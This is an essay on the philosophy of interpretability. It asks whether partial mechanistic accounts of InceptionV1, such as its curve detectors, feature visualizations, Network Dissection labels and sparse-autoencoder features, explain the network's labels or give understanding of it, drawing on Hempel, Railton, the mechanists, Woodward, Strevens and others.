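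This is a serious problem for any claim to understand a unit, because most of the activations a network uses are below the extremes. Weak activations were hard to explain even in the curve detectors, so the problem isn't specific to later layers. For the curve detectors, though, the team could also rely on drawn stimuli and an account of the weights. The harder task did not include InceptionV1, so we don't know whether its later units would have done worse than its early ones.

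### What feature visualizations can establish

Researchers rely more on generated images in later layers, where they have fewer other methods. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether these images are trustworthy. They first showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that the visualizations show something unrelated, while hardly changing the network's accuracy on photographs. Few people would do this to a network they wanted to understand, so the more important question is whether visualizations also mislead in ordinary networks.

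To find out, they generated images for the last layer of an unaltered InceptionV1. Each unit there stands for one of the network's labels, so nobody has to guess what it should respond to. They then compared the activations that different images produced in each of the earlier layers. Let c be the average similarity between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and d the similarity between photographs of different classes. If v is the similarity between a photograph of a cat and the generated "cat" image, their score amounts to

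score = (v − d) / (c − d)

A score of 1 means that the generated image activates a layer much as a real photograph of a cat does, while a score of 0 means that it resembles a cat photograph no more than an aeroplane photograph does.

The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The generated image therefore activates the "cat" unit largely through a different route than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization might differ from photographs in its edges and colours, but it should at least produce similar activations in the middle layers, where the network represents parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how the network processes natural images.

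That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The tests used images generated for the last layer, so they are weak evidence about a curve detector in mixed3b, which has only four layers before it and for which there was plenty of other evidence. But the results do undermine one use of visualization in later layers. A researcher might generate an image for a late unit, see a certain texture in it, and infer that the earlier neurons for that texture help produce the unit's response to photographs. That inference looks unsafe in InceptionV1.

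Geirhos and colleagues also prove a more general result about how well visualizations can predict a unit's activation f(x) for a new image x. At best, visualization provides the images with the highest and lowest activations, and those activations, f_max and f_min. Someone who always guesses the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, will be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of reading the visualizations can guarantee a smaller error, because two units can have exactly the same visualizations and behave very differently on all other images. For example, if f is 1 for a generated dog's head and 0 for a grey square, it could still take any value in between for a photograph of a fox. Without strong assumptions about f, it is impossible to guarantee even whether the activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

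This result concerns the worst case, which InceptionV1 evidently is not, since Borowski's participants reached 82% with generated images. The proof does show that visualizations can't be trusted without other knowledge of the network. Researchers got that knowledge from the weights for the curve detectors, but they mostly lack it for a polysemantic neuron in mixed4e.

### Units that people can name

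Some evidence suggests that later layers are easier to understand. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) introduced an automatic method for labelling units and found that detectors for objects and their parts became more common in later layers.

They began with a collection of images in which people had marked the regions that showed each of 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, they took the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% of its range across the whole collection. They then measured the overlap between those regions, M, and the regions marked for a concept, L:

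overlap score = area(M and L) / area(M or L)

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This is a low bar, since two regions of the same size would pass it if about 8% of each overlapped. But a high score is often impossible. Even a perfect detector for something that covered 5% of the images could score only 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

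They also asked people to judge units in AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, which they had trained to recognize scenes. A unit counted as interpretable if the raters agreed with a description someone had written for it earlier. For the interpretable units, the raters also judged the automatic label.

| Layer of AlexNet | Interpretable units | Automatic labels that raters accepted |
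|---|---|---|
| conv1 (nearest the input) | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% |

The automatic labels did badly in conv1 partly because the collection had few concepts for simple patterns. But that can't explain the second column, where people wrote the descriptions in their own words. Bau and colleagues suggest that people recognize and agree on objects better than they do the shapes and textures of the lower layers.

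The difference between naming a unit and explaining it is clearest in the first layer. A researcher can read exactly what every conv1 unit computes from its weights on the pixels, yet raters agreed on a description for only 59% of them. They agreed on 76% in conv5, where each unit's computation depends on four earlier layers. English has a word for "lamp" but none for most striped patterns, so a unit near the output can be easy to name even when its computation is very hard to explain.

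A unit's name can also misdescribe what it responds to. Räz objects that Network Dissection can choose only from its fixed list, so the best match may be just "the best of a bad lot", in Bas van Fraassen's phrase. People describing the regions freely aren't limited to a list, but one region usually fits several descriptions. Räz suggests that where we see an aeroplane, the network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Bau and colleagues' examples make this plausible. People described one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer as a window detector, while the automatic method labelled it "chequered". A unit in a version of GoogLeNet responded both to jets and to white ellipsoids.

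One of Bau and colleagues' experiments does suggest that the names reflect something real. They took the activations of all 256 units in conv5 and mixed them with a random rotation Q, which turned each unit into a weighted combination of all the others. If f(x) is the original list of activations and g is the rest of the network, they could undo the rotation before the next layer:

g(Qᵀ(Qf(x))) = g(f(x))

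The rotated network gives the same answers as the original but has detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. If people could find a meaning in almost any combination of units, the rotation would have made little difference to that number. So training seems to line up many concepts with individual units in this layer. Since both networks perform equally well, we also can't infer from a network's performance how many of its units are nameable.

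### Sparse autoencoders in the later layers

Sparse autoencoders can also split polysemantic neurons in later layers, including layers the original team found nearly opaque. Bozoukov reports that Gorton used them in 2024 to extract interpretable features from polysemantic neurons in mixed5b, the layer of "nonsensical collages", and traced a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b. This suggests that some of the obscurity came from looking at single neurons.

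Bozoukov's own work on mixed4a to mixed4e gives some idea of how features change across these layers. Among the mixed4b features that draw most on one of the layer's parallel branches, he found many for animals in a particular position or facing a particular way. Mixed4c had a mixture of these and more general animal features, and mixed4d and mixed4e had features for particular species. He also describes a small circuit in which mixed4b features for animals facing left and animals facing right feed a mixed4c feature for animal faces, which in turn feeds mixed4d features for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs. The first step resembles the dog-head circuit of 2020, in which separate pathways for left and right also converge.

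The circuit is less well established than the account of curves, partly because of how he looked for connections. To find the next feature in the chain, he removed the activations most closely related to a feature, saw where the next layer changed most, and picked the feature there that best matched the change. This shows that one feature affects another but not what computation the weights perform. He also trained the dictionary on only the ten positions with the strongest activations in each image, because most of the others showed background. That saves a lot of computation, but the dictionary may describe weaker activations badly, and people's predictions failed on weaker activations in Zimmermann's harder task.

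The number of features is also a problem. Bozoukov's dictionaries have 16 entries for every dimension of the layer, though only 32 are active at any position. Nobody could study every entry the way the team studied the curve detectors. Bozoukov gives examples of each type but no full list, and suggests automatic description as the next step. Automatic descriptions would still need testing, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) names testability alongside interpretability in its title.

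Sparse autoencoders also let researchers start with a network's last layers. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a ConvNeXt, a more recent kind of network, to recognize types of aircraft, and then trained an autoencoder on its final feature stage. A researcher working this way could describe the features just before the output well without knowing how the earlier layers compute them. Olah's team was in roughly the opposite position with InceptionV1.

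## Whether an incomplete explanation still explains

A researcher can know exactly how neuron 379 in mixed3b of InceptionV1 detects curves and have no idea how the later layers produce the label "dog". Philosophers of science were debating incomplete explanations decades before anyone studied the inner workings of neural networks, and their accounts differ on whether such a researcher has part of an explanation of the label or no explanation of it yet.

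Two facts help to compare the accounts. First, neuron 379 is strongly active when the network is shown a clean drawn curve at the neuron's preferred angle. Second, the network labels a certain photograph "dog". Suppose the account of the curve neurons is correct and the researcher knows all of it, but knows nothing about the seven mixed layers between mixed3b and the output.

### Does the label follow from the explanation?

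Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), treated an explanation as an argument. Its premises include at least one general law, and in the simplest type of explanation they logically imply the fact to be explained. People usually leave some premises out. If someone says that a lump of butter melted because it was in a hot frying pan, listeners accept the explanation even though it doesn't mention that butter melts when heated.

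The first fact passes this test fairly well, because the drawing, the weights, and the rule for computing a layer's activations together imply that neuron 379 will be strongly active.

Some explanations fall short in a more serious way, and Hempel called these partial explanations. His example comes from Freud, who once wrote "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes when it was still September. A patient had announced that she would arrive on that date, and Freud explained the slip by his wish that the day had already come. Even if we grant him a law that slips express wishes, it follows only that he would make some slip expressing this wish, not that he would write that date in that place. The explanation puts the slip in a wide class, while the fact to be explained puts it in a narrower class within that one. The explanation is weaker when the first class is wider.

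An account of InceptionV1 that implied the label would be "some breed of dog" would partially explain, in this sense, why a photograph got the label "beagle". The account of the curve neurons doesn't, because it implies only certain activations in mixed3b, and we can infer nothing about the label from these without the later weights.

Strictly speaking, though, it fits Hempel's definition, for a trivial reason that he pointed out in a footnote. Let F be "the photograph activates neuron 379" and G be "the photograph gets the label 'dog'", and suppose both are true. An argument that implies F also implies "F or G". Since "F or G" is true of every photograph labelled "dog", the argument puts our photograph in a wider class that contains the dog-labelled ones, just as Freud's explanation did with his slip. By this reasoning, a full explanation of almost any fact about the photograph would partially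 explain every other fact about it. Hempel agreed that such explanations can be worthless, but didn't try to say what separates them from useful ones.

A partial mechanistic explanation fits Carl Hempel's term "explanation sketch", meaning an outline that someone might later develop into a proper argument. "The early layers find curves, and the later layers use them to recognize dogs" is one example. Researchers can use it to decide where to look, but they can't yet check whether the network's label follows from it.

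Hempel's test concerns what the premises imply, not how much of the mechanism they mention. Suppose that someone heats a copper rod and stretches it at the same time. According to Hempel, the heating is enough to explain why the rod got longer, but not why it got longer by a particular amount. Something similar could be true of a network. Suppose a researcher showed that the dog-head features in a late layer put "dog" 6 points ahead of every other label, and that everything else in the layer could reduce this lead by at most 4 points. "Dog" would then win by at least

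6 − 4 = 2 points

These numbers are invented, but they show that an account could leave most of a layer unexplained and still imply the label, though not the exact score.

Hempel also argued that we can ask for explanations only of facts we can state in a sentence. Nobody could completely explain the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79, because it has infinitely many aspects, but one can ask why it lasted as long as it did. For the same reason, nobody could completely explain what the network does with this photograph. An explanation also need not explain its own premises, since requiring it to do so would lead to an infinite regress. A researcher can therefore use the curve neurons' weights to explain their activations without explaining why training produced those weights.

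### True fragments of a longer story

Peter Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, thought this picture was too strict about what counts as an explanation. If someone asks why a Geiger counter is clicking, "because that rock contains uranium" is a good answer, although it states no law and implies very little.

Railton's alternative begins with an "ideal explanatory text". For a fact with causes, this text would describe every node and link in the causal network that led to it, with the mechanisms and the laws behind them, at every level of description. Nobody could write it down, and it might be infinitely long, but a statement can still give us information about it. A statement is explanatory to the extent that it would let someone who didn't know what was in the text answer questions about it correctly. Explanations therefore lie on a continuum, from the whole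 text to statements that provide no information about it.

By this standard, the account of the curve neurons helps to explain "dog", as long as the photograph activated those neurons and they affected the result. They are then nodes in the causal network that led to the label. The account supplies much more of the text for the first fact, the neuron's response to a drawn curve. Railton would say that the researcher has explained both facts to some degree, whereas under Hempel's test the account fairly clearly explains the response to the drawn curve but only sketches an explanation of the label.

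One objection is that this makes explanation too easy, and Railton raised a version of it himself. Suppose someone "explains" a radioactive decay by saying that its ideal text contains more than a hundred words. This is true, and it tells us something about the text. Railton considered excluding information about a text's form, but decided against it because learning that a text is probabilistic rather than deterministic is explanatory. He tolerated such cases and placed them at the very bottom of the continuum.

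A more troubling version concerns true causal facts. The ideal text for "dog" must also describe the camera's electronics, the computer's power supply, and the dog's ancestry. "The computer was switched on" is therefore explanatory information about why the network chose the label "dog". Railton could reply that the context determines which parts of the text are worth mentioning. According to Lloyd and Anderson's *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993), Wesley Salmon suggested that the text could supply the objective fact about relevance that is missing from purely pragmatic theories of explanation.

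I don't think either reply saves the continuum as a measure of quality. A thousand pages on the camera's electronics would settle far more questions about the ideal text than one sentence about a dog-head neuron that raised the score for "dog", but the sentence better explains why the network chose that label. Railton's weaker claim, that a true part of the causal story is worth something even when we can't say how much, survives this objection. He admitted that we often can't say, because we don't have the ideal text to compare the part with.

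A narrower question excludes much of the irrelevant material. If we ask why the network chose "dog" and not "cat", the power supply is no longer relevant, since it would have been the same in either case. The curve neurons may well still be relevant, because a cat has a different outline. But a researcher who knows only the early layers can't tell which differences in curves affect the choice.

### Sketches with a step missing

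Another group of philosophers, often called the new mechanists, look at whether an explanation describes a system's parts and how they work together. According to *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), a complete description of a mechanism has no gaps that leave a step unintelligible. What counts as intelligible depends on the field. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions and leave out quantum mechanics. Researchers who study neural networks can presumably stop at multiplication and addition.

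Machamer and colleagues distinguish leaving out detail from leaving out a step. A mechanism schema is an abstract description that researchers can fill in with known parts. A mechanism sketch has black boxes, places where nobody yet knows what to fill in. The account of the curve neurons is a schema. It describes ten detectors together and leaves out their individual differences, but researchers filled it in well enough to build working detectors. As an explanation of "dog", the same account is only a sketch, with a black box from mixed3b to the output.

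Their main historical example has a similar gap. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed the energy source and the place where the protein forms, but nothing that could put the amino acids in the right order. The next year James Watson proposed that the order came from each amino acid fitting into a hole of the right shape in an RNA molecule. This was plausible and fitted the evidence at the time, but it was wrong. The RNA in question turned out to be too similar across species to produce such different proteins.

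The gap between curves and dogs could be filled in the same way, with curves that make up eyes and eyes that make up heads. The dog-head circuit suggests that some of this is true. But Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) classes a plausible story about how parts could produce a result as a "how-possibly" model, which does not become an explanation until there is reason to believe that the system works that way. In a 2014 chapter, Craver argued more generally that a representation carries explanatory information only when it describes the explanation that exists in the world.

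Craver also warns that "filler terms", such as "process", "encode" and "represent", can make a gap in an explanation look like one of its steps. They are harmless if people remember they are placeholders, or if the field already knows what to put in their place. For example, "inhibit" is harmless in InceptionV1 because it means that a weight is negative. But "combine" hides a gap in "the later layers combine curves into a dog", because nobody can say what it stands for.

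*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) shows how easily these terms enter an explanation. Rabiza argues that an image classifier is a mechanism in the new mechanists' sense. It begins with an image, applies a series of convolutions and other operations, and ends with a probability for each label. He writes that the early layers represent edges, lines and curves, and that higher layers capture more complex and abstract shapes. This is fine as a general introduction to classifiers. But in an explanation of a particular label, the description of the higher layers is a filler term, used exactly where knowledge of InceptionV1 runs out.

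Rabiza also sets out how researchers might replace such terms. First they decompose the network's task into smaller operations, then they localize each operation by finding the components that perform it. They may also recompose these components into a model that shows how the parts produce the behaviour together. The work on curves included all three steps, since the handmade detectors were a recomposition. For dogs, the team proposed a decomposition into left-facing and right-facing pathways and linked some of the operations to particular neurons, but did not rebuild the circuit.

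Recomposition seems more necessary for claiming that an explanation is complete. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, points out that philosophers who require an explanation to include all the relevant parts don't specify how to show that none is missing. He proposes using simulations to test whether the known parts are sufficient. Building curve detectors by hand was a test of this kind, and the results suggest that the explanation is close to complete for drawn curves but not for photographs.

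This also helps answer a common complaint against mechanists, that they must think every extra detail improves an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* records that Craver denies he is committed to this. Mechanists have replied that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the contrast one wants to explain. For example, we can probably ignore the long tail of small weights into neuron 379 when explaining why the neuron responds to a drawn curve and not to a straight line, but perhaps not when explaining why it responds to a curve in a dog's fur.

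### When a black box is acceptable

Mechanists object most to models that treat the whole system as a black box. Franklin-Hall (2016) writes in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that they consider a model unexplanatory if it consists of a single rule that maps inputs to outputs. One of Craver's examples is Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicts where the planets will appear without explaining why they move. Similarly, the people in Borowski's experiments could often predict which photograph would activate a unit more, but did not know how the network computed the difference.

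An explanation can be more acceptable when it leaves a smaller part of the mechanism unexplained. In *Depth* (2008), the philosopher Michael Strevens allows an explanation to describe a part only by what it does, as long as the explanation belongs to a framework that takes the part's behaviour for granted. Without such a framework, the explanation would also need to cover how the part produces that behaviour.

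For InceptionV1, it therefore matters which end of the network is in the box. A researcher who understood the later layers could put the curve detectors in the box and explain "dog" by assuming that certain neurons are active when there are curves at certain angles, which is a fact about the inputs to the later layers. A researcher who understood only the early layers would have to put the later ones in the box and assume that they turn these activations into "dog", which is the fact to be explained. So Strevens's view doesn't help much with "dog" if only the early layers are explained, although it would let someone explain the dog-head circuit without going back to the pixels.

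### Questions about what would have happened

In Craver's summary of James Woodward's theory, an explanation shows how a system would behave under different circumstances or interventions. Woodward calls requests for this information "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, and deeper explanations answer more of them. With this theory, we don't have to decide how many steps an explanation must include.

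The account of the curve neurons lets a researcher answer many such questions about neuron 379. If the curve turned by 90 degrees, the neuron would stop responding and another would become active. If the negative weights from detectors for the opposite angle were zero, the neuron would probably respond weakly to the opposite curve. But hardly any of these answers extend to the label. The researcher knows that the label can't change if every activation in mixed3b stays the same, but could have known that without studying the curve neurons.

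We could learn more about why the network outputs "dog" by experimenting on a later layer. Suppose researchers removed a dog-head detector and the network stopped labelling the photograph "dog". They would then know what the output would have been without the detector, even if their account of how the detector worked were wrong. On Woodward's view, this result would explain more about the label than the whole account of the curve neurons. A mechanist would call both the result and the account sketches of the process that leads to "dog", and would ask for the missing steps.

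An advantage of Woodward's standard is that researchers can directly test whether an explanation meets it. They predict the result of a change, make the change, and see whether they were right. But the standard doesn't always determine which of two explanations is better. One might predict what happens when researchers remove a neuron, and the other what happens when the dog turns its head. If each answers questions that the other doesn't, we need a way to decide which questions matter more.

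Craver uses Woodward's idea to defend mechanistic explanations. We can answer some what-if questions with a rule that only links inputs to outputs, but we can't use it to work out when the rule itself would break down. Knowing the mechanism can let us do that, but it doesn't always. For example, the description behind the handmade curve detectors didn't capture how the original neurons handle colours and textures. If that depends on the small weights, only a description that included them could have captured it, and that description would have been harder to follow.

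### An explanation that leaves nothing out

Anyone who has InceptionV1's weights can explain the label "dog" without gaps by writing down every multiplication, sum and ReLU that the network performs on the photograph.

This computational trace does well by most of the standards above. The label follows from it, as Hempel required. It includes every step, and each step is simple arithmetic. Someone who has the weights can also make any change to the photograph or a neuron and rerun the calculation to see the effect. But the trace gives only the lowest level of description, while Railton's ideal text covers every level, including any at which the network detects curves and heads.

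It is still a poor explanation, because nobody could understand it. Craver recognizes the same problem with his "ideally complete" descriptions of mechanisms, which he expects to be "utterly unilluminating to human beings".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from this problem and conclude that a good explanation has to be shorter than the data it explains. It should exploit regularities in the data, as the equation for a pendulum does when it replaces a long table of positions. Shortness is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand.

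They also want explanations to match what happens inside the network, which they call explanatory faithfulness. If an explanation predicts activations sᵢ at layer i, and the network's real activations are xᵢ, then the explanation is faithful to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at each layer i

over some set of inputs. This rules out an explanation that gets the right label by a different route. But it doesn't rule out the trace, for which sᵢ = xᵢ everywhere. An explanation of the early layers predicts nothing after mixed3b, so it can be faithful only up to that point.

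To compare explanations, we therefore need other standards as well. A companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), *Evaluating Explanations*, proposes a list of them, partly because of a case in which two teams explained how the same model did an algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right. Several of their standards balance accuracy against simplicity. For an explanation E, they define

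hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

where P(data | E) is the probability that E gives to the observations and k(E) is a measure of how complex E is. They call an explanation "hard to vary" if no small edit would increase this quantity. The name comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that good explanations are difficult to adjust when they turn out to be wrong.

Take k to be the length of the explanation in bits, and suppose that writing down one weight takes 16 bits. If removing an unimportant weight from the trace lowers the log probability by only 1 bit, then the edit increases hv by 15. The trace contains many weights like this, so it is not hard to vary, although it is perfectly accurate. (For the calculation to work, explanations have to predict a range of values. One that predicted exact activations would give a probability of zero to any other result.)

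Ayonrinde and Jaburi also reward explanations that connect separate observations. They call this co-explanation, and measure it as

log [ P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ) ]

Suppose an explanation implies that all ten curve detectors respond most strongly to the same radius, which is equally likely to be 30 or 60 pixels. We then find that the radius is 60 for all ten. Under the explanation, each result had a probability of 1/2, so the product of the ten probabilities is 1/1,024. But the probability of all ten together was also 1/2, because the first result made the others certain. The joint probability is 512 times the product, which is 9 bits of co-explanation. The trace would score zero bits because it already predicts each activation with certainty, so knowing one can't make another more likely.

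This measure favours the account of the curve neurons over a list of their weights, which seems right, but it does not address how the network gets from curves to the label "dog". Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability to identify a continuous causal chain from the cause to the thing explained. The account of the curve neurons does this for their response to a drawn curve, but not for the label.

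The earlier argument with the 6-point lead suggests how an explanation of "dog" could be short without stopping halfway through the network. A researcher would describe the dog-head features and show that nothing else in their layer could change the result. But showing this requires a limit on the effect of every unexplained feature, and the early layers can't provide that limit.

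## Whether an incomplete explanation gives understanding

Someone could have a full trace of InceptionV1's arithmetic for a photograph and still understand nothing about the network. An explanation can exist without anyone having read it, let alone understood it. So even if the account of the curve neurons explains something, we still have to ask what a researcher who knows it understands.

Feeling that we understand a network doesn't settle whether an incomplete explanation has given us understanding. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, quotes Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding." For example, the description of neuron 376 in mixed3b as a detector for furry boundaries made sense to the people who wrote it, until a sparse autoencoder split the neuron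 into two features.

### Can people understand without an explanation?

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, argues that people understand why something happens only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing that it is correct. If someone learns from a reliable source that Newton's laws imply Kepler's laws of planetary motion but can't see how, Strevens thinks they don't understand why Kepler's laws hold. The trace of InceptionV1 is correct, but nobody grasps it in this sense.

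Grasping an explanation doesn't give understanding unless the explanation is correct. Some creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may grasp every part of this story, but they don't understand how the canyon formed.

Peter Lipton had defended the opposite view in a 2009 paper, *Understanding Without Explanation*. He identified understanding with the benefits that explanations bring: knowledge of causes, of what must happen, of what could happen, and of how different cases fit a single pattern. People can also get these benefits in other ways. Someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards but be unable to put it into words. Lipton thought an explanation has to be something one can state, so this person has understanding without an explanation. Strevens replies that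 they do grasp an explanation but can't articulate it.

Another of Lipton's examples is closer to our problem. Malloy is a much better boxer than Wilson but has agreed to lose to him in the tenth round. Wilson instead knocks him out in the fifth with a lucky punch. Lipton thought a spectator who knew only about the agreement could understand why Wilson won, but Strevens thinks the spectator has the wrong explanation.

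Something similar could happen with a network. Suppose the dog's outline in a photograph would have been enough to get the label "dog", but the later layers relied on the fur instead. A researcher who knew only about the outline could have predicted the label but would be wrong about why the network produced it. Strevens seems right about both cases. The spectator understands why Wilson was going to win one way or another, but not why he won in the fifth round.

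Lipton also thought that an explanation that isn't true, but could have been, can show what is possible. The story in which curves make up eyes and eyes make up heads might be an example. Even if InceptionV1's later layers work differently, the story shows how a network could recognize a dog without storing a picture of one. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, allows that such cases can provide some understanding, but he treats explanation as the ideal. He argues that for each of Lipton's examples, there is a correct explanation that would provide the same understanding and more. He also points out that these substitutes can fail, as when a doctor makes a reasonable but wrong diagnosis and so misunderstands why the patient has the symptoms.

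Khalifa's position works well for partly explained networks. It lets us accept that the story about eyes and heads gives people some knowledge of what networks can do, without accepting that it shows why this network output "dog".

### Understanding why, and understanding a subject

These examples each concern a single fact, but people also say that they understand a subject, such as the French Revolution or InceptionV1. In his 2003 book *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*, Jonathan Kvanvig described this kind of understanding as a grasp of "explanatory and other coherence-making relationships" in a large body of information. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, gives the example of ferromagnetism, which one can understand only by seeing how temperature, visible magnetism and the underlying microphysics are connected. Some of these connections are explanatory,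 while others are only statistical, logical or evidential.

An understanding of why something happens is limited to the thing it explains. A researcher may understand very well why neuron 379 responds to a drawn curve but not why a photograph got the label "dog", and learning more about how the neuron computes its response won't help explain the label. Understanding InceptionV1 as a subject is different, because any connection the researcher grasps adds to it. For example, rotated copies of features are common in the early layers, and mirror images largely replace them in later layers. Knowing this doesn't explain any particular label, but it improves the researcher's understanding of the network a little.

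Strevens points out that understanding why, like understanding a subject, comes in degrees, since some explanations are deeper than others, and a person can be clear about most of an explanation and hazy about the rest. These are degrees of understanding one fact, though, so the researcher could understand almost fully why the neuron responds as it does without understanding at all why the network gives the label.

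We therefore lose information when we say that researchers "partly understand" InceptionV1. Thompson argues similarly that neuroscientists explain phenomena, not objects or systems, so "explaining the brain" is only shorthand for explaining all the phenomena the brain is involved in. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues advise scientists who use neural networks as models of vision to ask how much explanatory information a model carries about a stated phenomenon, not just whether the model explains it. Researchers who study the networks themselves could follow the same advice.

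### Foreseeing what a layer will do

According to Beisbart's summary of the philosopher Henk de Regt's 2017 book, people understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that is consistent, fits the evidence, and draws on a theory that is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to someone who can draw conclusions from it, such as roughly what will happen, without doing exact calculations.

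A researcher who knows the account of the curve neurons passes this test for mixed3b, since they can predict roughly how the detectors will respond if someone rotates a drawn curve or changes certain weights. A researcher who has only the trace fails it, because they would have to rerun the whole calculation to learn anything about a new picture.

The researcher can predict something about a later layer only if they may look at its weights. Suppose a neuron in mixed4a, the next layer, has large positive weights from curve detectors arranged in a ring, each at the right angle for its place in the ring. The researcher can predict that the neuron will respond to circles. Such predictions are probably the most useful thing an explanation of early layers provides for later ones, but they extend only one layer at a time, because interpreting the next set of weights requires a description of mixed4a.

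Without the later weights, the researcher can predict very little. If the dog moves to the other side of the picture, its head will activate roughly the same neurons at a new position, but anyone who knows that InceptionV1 is a convolutional network could predict this without knowing about curve neurons. If we turn the photograph upside down, the researcher knows that activity in mixed3b will move from each curve detector to the one for the opposite angle, but not whether the label will still be "dog". The symmetry of the early layers could even mislead them into expecting the later layers to treat dogs the same way at every angle.

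Beisbart also describes Alison Hills's more detailed list of the abilities required to understand why something is so. A person must be able to follow someone else's explanation, give it in their own words, infer the fact from the explanation, and supply the explanation when given the fact. They must also be able to make both inferences for slightly different cases. For the label "dog", someone who knows only the early layers has at best part of the first ability. If a colleague worked out how the later layers use curves, that person could follow the explanation from its starting point, while others would have to take the claims about curves on trust.

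An incorrect account of a network could pass de Regt's test for understanding. De Regt (2015) writes in *Scientific understanding* that the crucial condition is whether a theory is intelligible, not whether it is true. But as Thompson notes, people can fully understand and use an incorrect theory. De Regt's 2017 definition does require the explanation to fit the evidence, yet a wrong account of a circuit might fit everything researchers had tried so far. Passing the test therefore shows that people can use an account, but they need other evidence, such as the patterns in the network's weights, that the network works that way.

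### Understanding from accounts that are not strictly true

The account of the curve neurons isn't strictly true either, since it leaves out a ReLU and many small weights. If understanding required a strictly true explanation, almost nobody would understand anything about a large network.

Scientists constantly use models they know to be false, and Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that these models can contribute to understanding as they stand. The ideal gas model, for example, leaves out the long-range forces that real molecules exert on each other. It still helps people understand Boyle's law, according to which halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature roughly doubles its pressure.

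Strevens accepts that people gain understanding from the model but denies that they gain it from a falsehood. He interprets the model as a true claim that long-range forces make no difference to whether Boyle's law approximately holds. On his view, a simplification is correct if what it leaves out makes no difference to the fact people want to explain.

This is a useful standard for neural networks because researchers can often test whether an explanation meets it. When they leave out the small weights, they imply that these weights don't affect how neuron 379 responds to a clean curve. The handmade detectors support this claim for drawn curves, but not for a curve in a dog's fur.

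We know even less about whether the simplification is correct for the label "dog", because the researchers didn't test how the handmade detectors would affect the network's labels. Small errors in mixed3b might fade over the next seven layers, or they might add up. So an account can be close enough to the truth to help us understand the neuron but not the output. Elgin could agree with this, because she also judges a falsehood by what it helps people understand. She disagrees with Strevens about whether to call a successful simplification true, but it doesn't much matter here who is right.

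### How much does someone understand?

In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), Khalifa proposed a way to compare how well people understand a fact. He calls all the correct explanations of the fact, and the relations between them, its explanatory nexus. Other things being equal, one person understands the fact better than another if they grasp more of the nexus, or if their grasp of it is closer to scientific knowledge.

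Khalifa's principles work well for comparing a researcher's understanding before and after a year of learning more, but less well for comparing people who have different partial explanations. If Ana understands the curve neurons, and Ben knows only that removing a dog-head detector changes the label, each knows something the other doesn't. We can't use the principles to determine which of them grasps more of the label's nexus.

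Neuroscientists have tried to put a number on their understanding of the brain. In 2005, Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked how much researchers understood about the primary visual cortex, or V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. They reasoned roughly as follows:

share understood = share of neurons sampled × share of those neurons' responses predicted

Both shares were well below 1. Electrodes tend to miss neurons that are small or rarely active, and models that predict a neuron's response to simple patterns do worse with natural scenes. Olshausen and Field concluded that researchers understood perhaps 10% to 20% of what V1 does. With a round figure of 40% for each share, for example, the result is

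0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

We can do a similar calculation for InceptionV1. By Olah's estimate, his team understood about 3,000 of 10,000 neurons. For neuron 379, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the average activation. This isn't quite the same as the share of responses predicted, and there is no reason to think that it holds for other neurons, but if we use it for all 3,000 we get

0.3 × 0.55 ≈ 0.17

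So the two results are almost the same, but people seem to understand InceptionV1 better than they understood V1 in 2005. Researchers have every weight in InceptionV1, they have traced curve detection back to the pixels, and one of them built working curve detectors by hand. Nobody could do anything comparable for V1. The formula leaves this out because it measures coverage, which is how much of the activity a description accounts for.

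Coverage differs from understanding partly because people can predict responses without understanding them. Colaço and colleagues cite work by Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, who used a deep neural network to predict how visual neurons would respond to new stimuli, much more accurately than traditional models could. Researchers still dispute whether such networks explain anything about vision. If scientists had a network that perfectly predicted every neuron in V1, the formula would give 100%, but they might just have a second system they didn't understand.

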